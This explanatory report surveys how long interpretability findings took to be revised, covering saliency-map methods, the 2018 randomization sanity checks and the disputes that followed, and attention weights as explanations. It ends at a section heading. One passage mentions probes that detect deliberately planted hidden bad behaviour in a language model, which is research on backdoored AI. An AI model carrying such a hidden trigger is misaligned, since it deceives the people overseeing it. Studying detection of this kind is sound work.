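# How long interpretability findings took to be revised or qualified

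## What interpretability claims say and how a revision is dated

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to find out what happens inside a neural network and why it produces its outputs. The question arises because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers have offered many partial answers, such as a map of the pixels behind an image label or a layer in which a language model stores a fact. Several of the best-known answers later turned out to be wrong, or right only for some models and tasks, often after other people had built on them. Measuring how long such corrections took requires knowing what each result claimed, what could have counted against it, and which events mark the beginning and end of that period.

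### Activations, gradients and probes

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. A small one might sort photographs of birds into "heron" and "other". Each photograph enters as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The first layer computes many weighted sums of these numbers and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The results are the layer's activations. The next layer does the same to those activations, so layer $k$ computes $h_k = g(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k)$, where $h_k$ is the activations, $W_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights, and $g$ is the non-linear function. The last layer produces a score for each label. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations differ for every photograph. Language models work the same way on pieces of words instead of pixels, and add attention layers, which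 mix information between positions in the text.

A gradient measures sensitivity. Suppose the score for "heron" is 4.00, and brightening one pixel by 0.01, with everything else fixed, raises it to 4.03. The gradient of the score with respect to that pixel is then about 3. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights to find which way to adjust each one, but pixel gradients can also be used to make a saliency map. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel, and the simplest kind of map shades each pixel by the size of its gradient, as *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* explains (Chaszczewicz, 2023). Such a map shows the effect of tiny changes to one photograph, which may differ from the effect of painting out a whole region.

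A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared it to a thermometer because it measures the network without changing it. The researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the activations $h$ at one layer, labels each input with the property of interest, and fits new weights so that $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, which turns scores into probabilities, predicts the label. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Bürger and colleagues, who fed true and false statements to Meta's small language model Llama-3-8B. After some pre-processing, their classifier used the activations of layer 12 to distinguish true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

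A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can recover a property from a network's activations, but not whether later layers use that property. The probe may also be relying on a different property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes how a probe for grammatical category can work because the activations identify the individual word, and particular words go with particular categories. Probes can work well even on an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small digit-recognition network with random weights, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers.

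Researchers guard against this with randomization tests, which compare a method's output on a trained model with its output when the weights, the labels or parts of the method are random. Barez and colleagues recount that Hewitt and Liang also trained their probes on random labels, and credited them only with the difference in accuracy between the real and random labels. A failed probe is also weak evidence that information is absent, since the information may be there in a form that no linear classifier can recover. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives syntactic structure as an example.

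### Plausible and faithful explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other, but people tend to judge saliency maps by eye and so confuse the two.

Suppose a network that identifies birds relies on reeds to recognize herons, because nearly all the herons in its training photographs stood in reeds. When it labels a photograph "heron", a heat map highlights the bill and long neck, which would seem plausible to an ornithologist. But the heat-map method only brightens sharp outlines near the middle of a picture, where photographers put birds. If a researcher pastes the same bird onto a lawn, the label changes to "other", while empty reeds are still labeled "heron". This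 shows that the map marks the wrong region. If she then replaces all the weights with random numbers, so that the network can no longer recognize herons, the map over the neck looks the same as before, which shows that it depends very little on the network.

A map that highlighted the reeds would have been faithful. It would still have looked wrong to the ornithologist, because reeds are a poor way to identify a bird, but the fault would be in the network, not the map. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) also distinguishes fidelity to the model from correct reasoning about the task. Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude human opinion of an explanation's quality from faithfulness tests, because anyone able to judge faithfulness by inspection would already understand the model. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation,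 and believes the explanation gives the model's real reasons.

The field mostly lacks ground truth, an independently known correct answer against which to check an explanation. The heron case has one only because it is invented. A researcher can plant a cue, for example by assembling photographs in which only the reeds predict the label, and then see whether the map finds it. Chaszczewicz warns that success on a planted cue may not carry over to the data people care about. Elsewhere, researchers use indirect tests that rest on differing assumptions, so their results can vary across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats the measurement of faithfulness as an open problem.

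### Three kinds of claim

Surveys usually sort the field by method. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) distinguishes four kinds. Behavioural methods use only inputs and outputs, and attributional methods trace an output back to parts of the input. Concept-based methods look for known concepts in the activations, and mechanistic methods aim to reconstruct the computation itself. For dating revisions, it is more useful to sort findings by what they claim, because the claim determines what would count as evidence against it.

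The claim that a method explains a model's outputs is a claim of faithfulness. People have used saliency maps and attention weights as explanations of this kind. The claim loses support if the explanation stays the same while the model changes, as in the random-weight experiment, or if the output does not change when a researcher erases the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest. Jacovi and Goldberg trace erasure tests to the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently, which they report without endorsing. A critic who rejects that assumption can reject the test.

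A different assertion is that a certain mechanism or fact sits in a certain place. Causal tracing of facts in language models led to claims of this sort; contrast-consistent search, a way of finding what a model "knows" without labels, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many supposedly meaningful units, belong here too in their early form. The evidence comes from intervention. Barez and colleagues define the necessity of a set of components as the share of performance that disappears when a researcher overwrites their activations with reference values:

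$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance with the components overwritten}}{\text{performance of the intact model}}$$

The necessity of a set of components is the share of a model's performance that is lost when a researcher overwrites them. Their sufficiency is the share that survives when she overwrites everything else instead. If a model names the capitals of 90% of countries, but only 30% after she overwrites three layers, the necessity of those layers is 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67. Barez and colleagues ask for a comparison with random sets of the same size, because 0.67 means little if three layers picked at random give 0.60. If overwriting the components changes nothing, the model may still normally use them, because the information may have had a second route through the model.

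Another kind of claim is that a tool is useful for a task that can be stated without mentioning interpretability, such as flagging harmful requests. A baseline, meaning a simpler method given the same task and data, counts against this claim if it does as well or better. How the tool works hardly matters to the claim. Barez and colleagues describe probes that MacDiarmid and colleagues used to detect hidden, deliberately planted bad behaviour in a language model. The probes separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99%, where guessing would give 50%. Barez and colleagues accept this as successful detection but decline to treat it as an account of the mechanism.

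An explanation's usefulness is not evidence that it is faithful to what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because correct answers would come with sensible-looking explanations, but the highlights would reflect nothing the model had computed. Much of the later argument arose because readers took evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another.

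### Six dates for one claim

Suppose now that the heat-map method from the heron example has a history. Six events in it are worth dating.

| Event | Meaning | Invented history | Months from claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim date | First public statement of a finding, or of the use of a method as an explanation | March 2015: a preprint presents the maps as showing why networks choose a label | 0 |
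| First warning | First public reason for doubt, with or without a full test | November 2015: a blogger remarks that maps from two very different networks look alike | 8 |
| First direct test | First public experiment or proof aimed at the claim that contradicts or narrows it | September 2017: a second group publishes the lawn and random-weight experiments | 30 |
| Authors' own qualification | The original authors narrow the claim in public | January 2018: the inventors restrict it to photographs with plain backgrounds | 34 |
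| Reply | A public defence of the claim, or a criticism of the test | June 2018: a third group objects that pasted birds resemble nothing in the training data, so the network's outputs on them show little | 39 |
| Change in use | Users drop the method or put it to a different purpose | February 2020: a popular software package removes the maps from its standard settings | 59 |

The same history can give a delay of 8 months, two and a half years or nearly five years, depending on which event counts as the revision. Someone could make the field look quick to correct itself by choosing the blog post, or slow by choosing the software package. The delay also depends on the starting date. If the inventors had posted the method in August 2014 only as a way to make attractive pictures, with no claim that it explained anything, counting from that month to the first direct test would give 37 months.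 Counting from a conference talk in December 2015 would give 21.

The word "lag", where no other end point is named, means the time from the claim date to the first direct test, which is 30 months in this case. A warning costs little to issue and may be mistaken, and a change in use seldom has a clear month, whereas an experiment comes with a date and a result that other people can check. The choice has a price. The test may itself be faulty, so the lag measures how long it took before somebody checked in public, which can differ from how long it took to get the matter right. (It also exists only for claims that somebody did test and contradict, which distorts any average.)

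If the third group is right about the pasted birds, the lawn experiment keeps its date but becomes much weaker evidence, while the random-weight experiment is unaffected. Real disputes are often this messy. Chaszczewicz looked at explanation methods for images, text and graphs and found that in each case researchers demonstrated a method in a simple setting, later experiments cast doubt on it, and then the evaluations began to contradict one another. The last three events in the table may therefore happen in a different order, or not at all.

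### Refutation, qualification and disuse

A refutation shows that a claim is false as stated, while a qualification keeps the claim but limits it to certain models, tasks or meanings. Revisions are often qualifications. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers, by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that both accounts were partly right, and that the two papers were not directly comparable because of how each group had run its experiments. It is fairer to record this as two qualifications than as two refutations.

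Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find some input on which it goes wrong. Any method would eventually be judged "not faithful" by that standard, so they would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. On that view, a single counterexample usually qualifies a claim rather than refuting it. The random-weight result is more serious because it removes the reason for thinking that the map was about the network at all.

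Disuse is separate from revision, because people may drop a sound method when a faster one arrives and may go on using an unsound one for years. Even formal retraction does not reliably stop them. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) sampled 400 retracted papers from across the sciences and found that 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. Some of those citations may be critical, but it seems unlikely that most are.

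Interpretability papers seem to be seldom retracted, but this is an inference from the rules and customs of machine-learning conferences, since nobody appears to have counted the retractions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, complain that the large conferences have no editorial boards able to remove a flawed paper after acceptance and no procedure for attaching errata, and that voluntary withdrawal at that stage is "culturally abnormal". Theirs is a position paper, and they admit that it relies partly on anecdote. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, found 5.65 retractions per 10,000 publications at the ACM, the main society for computing, with 98.3% of them connected to a single incident. But the ten publishers he studied do not include NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the conferences where much interpretability work appears.

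Retraction would often be inappropriate anyway. Oppenlaender describes it as a response to misconduct or to flaws that invalidate a paper's findings, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that results can reproduce even when the interpretation of them is misleading. The heat maps in the invented preprint would come out the same today. Only the claim about what they show would have to be withdrawn, and no publisher's notice would record the month when that happened.

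The dates have to come from later papers, revised preprints and posts, and this record is incomplete. Lan and colleagues describe criticism scattered over blogs, social-media threads, chat servers and private correspondence, some of it at risk of deletion. Even a critique in a reviewed venue can get little attention. Schaeffer and colleagues cite one in the online journal *Distill* that had 2% as many citations as the paper it answered. The first doubt about a finding may therefore have come earlier than the surviving documents suggest. The dates of first direct tests are less affected because experiments more often end up in papers, but a negative result posted only in a chat channel would still be missing.

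## Saliency maps, the randomization tests of 2018, and the later doubts about those tests

A saliency map marks each pixel of an image by its importance to a network's output. Researchers have offered these maps as faithful explanations of why a classifier chose a label. For deep networks, the claim goes back to December 2013, and its best-known test came in 2018. By then, at least seven methods of making the maps were common. Some did well on the test and others did badly, so a single date for all saliency maps would be misleading.

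### Seven ways to draw a map

Let $x$ be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and $S(x)$ the score that a network gives to one label. The plain-gradient map is

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to a network trained on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. They reasoned from a linear model. If the score is $w \cdot x + b$, the size of each weight in $w$ shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient supplies that function's weights. (Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique in Bayesian classification in 2010.)

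Simonyan and colleagues expected the highlighted pixels to coincide with the object. They used the maps to start a segmentation program, drew a box around each segment, and entered the boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system was trained on more than image labels. This was a respectable result, but it shows that the maps help to find objects, not that they are faithful. If a network recognizes herons by the reeds around them, a faithful map would highlight the reeds, and the box would be in the wrong place.

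Gradients can also miss an input that plainly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the map gives no credit to the only input there is. One popular variant, which Shrikumar and colleagues discussed in May 2016, multiplies the gradient by the input, pixel by pixel:

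$$E_{\text{grad} \odot \text{input}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

In a linear model, this product is exactly what each pixel adds to the score. It does not solve the problem in the example, though, because 2 × 0 is still 0.

The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in March 2017 is called integrated gradients. It adds up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline image $x'$, usually a black one, to the actual image:

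$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - x') \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0 in the one-input example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore ½, and the input gets 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the values for all the pixels add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property known as completeness.

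SmoothGrad, from June 2017, deals with a different problem. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, noticed that the gradient can swing sharply between two images that a person cannot tell apart, which would explain why gradient maps look speckled. They average the maps of $n$ copies of the image, each with fresh random noise $g_i$ added:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} E(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

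They liked the results best with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

Guided backpropagation is older and cruder. It alters the backward pass that computes the gradient, at the units known as ReLUs, which turn negative numbers into zero. An ordinary backward pass lets a signal through such a unit only if the unit was active for this image. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), had introduced a visualization method that instead lets the signal through only if the signal itself is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, imposed both conditions:

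$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

Here $f^l$ is the unit's activation and $R^{l+1}$ is the signal arriving from the layer above. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that the result is no longer a true gradient. They wanted to see what the higher layers of a new network had learned, and claimed only that their pictures were sharper than earlier ones. Researchers later began treating those pictures as explanations of a network's decisions.

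Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in October 2016 in *Grad-CAM* (2016), made the stronger claim from the start, offering "visual explanations" for decisions. It works at the last convolutional layer, where the network has reduced the image to a stack of coarse grids of activations $A^k$. It averages the gradient of the score over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get a weight, adds up the grids with those weights, and keeps the positive part:

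$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The resulting map is a blurry patch. For finer detail, Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the patch by the guided-backpropagation map of the same image.

### Doubts on record before 2018

Most of these researchers judged their maps by eye. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth, so they looked through a random sample of 200 images and checked whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. The map of the heron's bill and neck would have done very well by that standard. The evidence for Grad-CAM was better, because it came from a test that maps could not have passed if they ignored the network. A shorter paper of November 2016, also called *Grad-CAM* (2016), reports that Guided Grad-CAM maps helped untrained people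 tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both made the same predictions.

Sundararajan and colleagues did not trust experiments to show whether a saliency map was right. If erasing the highlighted pixels lowers the score, the map may be right, or the score may have fallen because the network had never seen an image with holes in it. They found this problem in every empirical test they could think of, so they set out axioms that a method should satisfy. One, called sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and get different outputs, that feature receives some credit. The plain gradient violates this axiom in the one-input example, and they showed that guided backpropagation violates it too.

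Mahendran and Vedaldi had already shown in 2016 that maps from some methods in the same family as guided backpropagation barely depend on which neuron they are supposed to explain. Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation was the worst of the methods they compared at separating two objects in one photograph. They also pointed out that multiplying a map by the image can add the image's own edges to the map, and that this multiplication can never highlight a black ball if black is coded as zero. Ghorbani and colleagues in October 2017 and Kindermans and colleagues that November demonstrated ways to manipulate saliency maps. In 2018, Nie and colleagues gave a theoretical argument that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input, so under certain conditions its maps do not change when the weights are random.

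### The first randomization test and the reply to it

The weight-randomization test first appeared in a short workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the saliency maps. They compared the old and new maps on 200 images using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The paper concluded that networks with random weights produce explanations visually and numerically similar to those of trained networks.

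In June 2018, two of the three inventors of integrated gradients replied to the workshop paper in *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018). They reran the experiment on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and traced the result for their own method to two choices in the analysis. One was to include the black background, which makes up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. With a black baseline, integrated gradients assign exactly zero to every black pixel whatever the network, so any two maps agree perfectly on most of the image. Even two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half the entries in each are set to zero at the same positions.

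The other choice was to take absolute values before comparing the maps. Suppose an image has three pixels with brightness 0, 0.1 and 1. A trained network has gradients of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3 there, and a random one has −0.2, 0.6 and −0.5. In the simplest case, gradient times input, the maps are (0, −0.04, 0.3) and (0, 0.06, −0.5). Each nonzero pixel pushes the score in opposite directions in the two networks, and the rank correlation of the maps is −1. Without the signs, both maps rank the pixels in order of brightness and the correlation is +1. Integrated gradients also contain the factor $x - x'$, which is the image when the baseline is black, so the image remains visible in the map however thoroughly the gradients are scrambled.

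When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero as the weights became random. When they used absolute values and only non-black pixels, it levelled off at about 0.4. They showed that multiplying an image by two different lists of random numbers gives two results with a correlation of 0.42. They concluded only that this experiment had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy, and they conceded that people look at pictures rather than signed numbers. Their defence therefore supports the method's values much better than the grey heat maps that users see.

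### The experiments of October 2018

The longer paper that replaced the workshop version in October 2018 took these objections into account and narrowed the claim. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the premise that some tasks require an explanation to depend on the network or its training data. For example, a map cannot help debug a network if the map stays the same when the network is ruined. They randomized either the weights or the training labels and looked for methods whose maps did not change.

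The 2018 tests randomized weights in two ways. Cascading randomization started at the output and worked down, randomizing one more layer or block at a time until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet network. Independent randomization scrambled one layer and left the others as trained, which shows what each layer contributes. The tests also covered smaller networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

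They also measured similarity in more ways, computing Spearman's correlation with and without absolute values. On ImageNet they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a correlation of the edge directions in the two maps. To see what low scores looked like, they compared real gradient maps with pure noise and got values very close to zero on every measure.

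The other test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used shuffled labels. The researchers randomly assigned the training labels to images and trained new networks until they matched more than 95% of those labels. The networks could do this only by memorizing, and they did no better than chance on new images. The paper explains the reason for the test with a medical example. If an explanation looks the same after someone has randomly assigned diagnoses to CT scans, it cannot have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

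| Method | First presented | Months to October 2018 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | December 2013 | 58 | Passed both tests |
| Guided backpropagation | December 2014 | 46 | Failed; no change under random weights |
| Gradient times input | May 2016 | 29 | Mixed; signs scrambled, picture still recognizable |
| Grad-CAM | October 2016 | 24 | Passed both tests |
| Guided Grad-CAM | October 2016 | 24 | Failed; no change under random weights |
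| Integrated gradients | March 2017 | 19 | Mixed, as for gradient times input |
| SmoothGrad | June 2017 | 16 | Changed substantially with shuffled labels |

The mixed results confirmed points on both sides of the earlier exchange. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signed correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, as Sundararajan and Taly had found on MNIST. Yet the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps after several blocks of Inception were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate one.

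The results for guided backpropagation were less ambiguous. In a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the method's map for one X-ray was almost indistinguishable from the map it produced for the same architecture with random weights. Training on shuffled labels had some visible effect on the maps, but the map of a handwritten zero still gave positive importance to most of the digit.

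Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes of brightness and involves no network at all. Its pictures looked much like theirs. An analysis of a tiny network suggests why. The network slides one random 3 × 3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is then

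$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area all nine values of $a$ are the same, and they are the same at the next pixel too, so the map there is flat. Near an edge the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the map changes with it. Edges therefore show up although the network has learned nothing. Whether this carries over to deep networks is a guess, and the paper offers it as one.

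The table counts Grad-CAM as a pass, although by SSIM it scored about as high on Inception as the two methods that failed, which would make it look insensitive to the weights. SSIM may be a poor measure for its maps, which are smooth and coarse. Guided Grad-CAM failed, although people in 2016 had used its maps to tell two networks apart. Perhaps they had relied on the coarse patch, which depends on the network, while the similarity measures mostly reflected the fine lines that guided backpropagation adds.

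### How long the claims had stood

For guided backpropagation, the lag is at most 42 months, from December 2014 to June 2018. The workshop paper was public by then, since the reply to it had appeared. The lag is 46 months if only the fuller October paper counts. It is 20 months if counted from October 2016, when Selvaraju and colleagues used the method to explain decisions. There is a good case for this later start, because Springenberg and colleagues had claimed much less for the method. The experiments of Mahendran and Vedaldi could also serve as the end point, which would make the lag from December 2014 less than two years. They are better treated as a warning, since they concerned which neuron a map describes and did not settle whether training mattered.

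The plain gradient passed the randomization test, so the test did not revise the claim about it. The flat-function problem narrowed that claim, and Sundararajan and colleagues credit this problem to 2016 work by Shrikumar and colleagues. If that work is the May 2016 paper, the lag is 29 months. For integrated gradients, the workshop paper came at most 15 months after the method. The contradiction was soon reduced to the qualification that absolute-value pictures of the method can mislead, although its signed values do respond to the weights.

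### Whether the choice of task decided the result

The most direct challenge to the October paper came three years later. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) observe that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A saliency map from a network with random weights may still highlight the digit because it is the only thing there, and a map from a trained network should highlight it too. The two maps then agree because both are correct, so their agreement is not evidence against the saliency method. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that ImageNet has the same flaw, because its photographs tend to show a single object in the middle.

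They put this in the language of causal inference. The question is what effect the choice of model $M$, trained or random, has on the map $S$. But the task $T$ influences both the trained model and the images $X$ on which people draw the maps, so it can create or hide a connection between model and map. The usual correction is to compare the maps within each task and then average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big)\, \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

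Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the map for a model trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ is the map for a random model. Adebayo and colleagues in effect looked only at natural tasks, and Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to consider only those tasks when the aim is to rule out a method altogether.

So they built tasks in which a trained network has to depend on parts of the image that a random one would not. In one, they removed the bottom half from 50% of the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. On the same unaltered digit, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. In another, each image held a digit and sometimes an added shape. One network learned to identify the digit and another the shape, each with 99% accuracy, and the maps highlighted the object each network had been trained to identify. They also joined ImageNet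 photographs in pairs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and let only one of the two determine the label. After training, guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso but not the baboon.

This refutes the strongest reading of the 2018 result, that guided backpropagation never depends on the model, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to use the method. Yona and Greenfeld accept that on ordinary MNIST the two maps barely differ. Someone with a real network and a real X-ray does not know whether the task resembles the espresso pairs or the digits, and the map looks convincing in both cases. Their evidence also consists of example maps that readers must compare by eye, though here the correct region is known because they designed the task. They do not dispute the basic principle. Their main worry is that the test is too easy, because once the tasks are varied, both the plain gradient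 and guided backpropagation pass, and the test no longer separates them.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues had found something similar in June 2021, when the same methods did well on some models and tasks and badly on others.

### Noise, and layers that stay as they were

The objections that Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, published that November begin with a conflict between two tests. They ran an erasure test on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, replacing the 30 regions that a map ranked highest with blurred copies and recording how far the score fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which hands the score back through the network layer by layer. Under weight randomization the order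 was reversed. (Several of the co-authors had helped to invent LRP in 2015, so they had a stake in the matter, as Sundararajan and Taly did in theirs.)

Part of their explanation lies in the similarity measure. For two patches $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is tiny. A "method" that ignored the network and printed fresh noise each time would therefore get nearly the best possible score. The noise comparison in the 2018 paper already contained this fact, since random maps scored almost exactly zero there. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave a good deal like noise, and Binder and colleagues conclude that this helps the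 plain gradient to its good result.

Their other argument is about the direction in which Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the networks, from the top layers down. A partly scrambled network can be written as $g(\phi(x), \theta_R)$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers, still as trained, and $g$ is the upper layers with random weights $\theta_R$. If $\phi$ does not respond to a patch of lake or grass, no choice of $g$ can make the output respond to it, so a faithful map must leave that patch dark both before and after the scrambling. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to keep their larger influence on the layers above. Binder and colleagues prove that if two groups of activations, equal in number but one at least ten times as strong as the other, feed into a unit with random weights, the weak group has about a 3% chance of contributing more.

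Some architectures add a third source of stability. In ResNets, a common family of image networks, skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged. After Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with its original scores. Because the network had mostly stayed the same, a saliency map that changed completely would have misrepresented it.

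These arguments apply to partial randomization, but guided backpropagation did worst under total randomization. In the bone X-ray example, no trained layer was left to keep the map stable. The most likely explanation is the one Nie and colleagues proposed, that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input. Its success in the erasure test doesn't settle whether its maps depend on what the network learned. Erasing an object's edges may lower the score even if the map would have highlighted them regardless of the network's training, and Binder and colleagues admit that the altered images are partly implausible inputs.

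Binder and colleagues reach a milder conclusion than their title suggests. They agree that a change in the weights that alters a network's predictions should also alter its explanations. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomization has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Adebayo and colleagues had similarly described their experiments as checks to run before using a method, not as a final verdict on it. But by 2022, according to Binder and colleagues, some researchers were choosing and discarding methods based on this test alone.

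### Maps in medicine

Medical uses were part of the case for saliency maps from early on. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues imagined a network that diagnoses a condition from a scan and shows the doctor which part of the image led to its recommendation, so that she can allow for the network's weaknesses. By 2018 a published system for finding shadows in ultrasound images used guided backpropagation, and Adebayo and colleagues cite it beside their CT example. This use rests on a claim that the maps are useful. They may help as a sort of edge detector, and people can check the result against shadows that a specialist has marked.

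The doctor's case is different, because she has to decide whether to trust one recommendation about one patient. Binder and colleagues object that weight randomization is far removed from such uses, since nobody deploys a network with random layers. They consider erasure tests more relevant because these examine the trained network itself. But a map that would look the same for an untrained network gives her no reason to trust this one. Even if the map does change with the weights, she would still need evidence that it marks the part of the scan the recommendation depends on.

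## Attention weights as explanations, from 2014 to the dispute of 2019 and its outcome

Making a saliency map takes an extra computation after a network has produced its output, but many language networks compute something that looks like one while producing the output. These attention weights are positive numbers, one for each input word, that add up to 1. Researchers displayed them as heat maps over the text and presented the darkest words as the reasons for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019) disputed this practice in February in *Attention is not Explanation*. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in August with *Attention is not not Explanation*, which agrees with the first paper on more points than the titles suggest.

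### Scores, softmax and a weighted sum

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced this form of attention in September 2014 to fix a fault in translation networks. Earlier networks squeezed the whole source sentence into one list of numbers, whatever its length, and did badly on long sentences. The new network kept separate activations $h_j$ for each source position $j$ and mixed them afresh for every word it wrote:

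$$e_j = a(s, h_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad c = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j$$

Here $s$ is the network's state just before it generates the next word, and $a$ is a small network, trained along with the rest, that scores each position. The middle formula, called softmax, turns the scores into weights, and $c$ is the mixture the network uses from then on. A text classifier doesn't generate words, so it uses trained parameters in place of $s$.

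Suppose a classifier reads the review "a dull film" and gives the three words scores of 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials of the scores are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. For simplicity, suppose also that each word's activation is a single number: 0 for "a", −3 for "dull" and 0 for "film". The weighted sum is about −2.0, which a final logistic step turns into a 12% probability that the review is favourable. A heat map of the weights would show "dull" as the darkest word, correctly marking it as the word that made the prediction unfavourable. Swapping the weights of "a" and "dull" raises the probability to 43%.

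Now suppose an earlier layer has already spread the effect of "dull" to its neighbours, so that the activations are −1.8, −2.1 and −1.9. The same weights again give about −2.0 and a probability of 12%, and the heat map is identical. But swapping the weights of "a" and "dull" now raises the probability only to 14%. The map still highlights one word, although the output hardly depends on which position gets the weight. Much of the 2019 dispute was about networks that mix information between words in this way.

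### From alignment pictures to reasons

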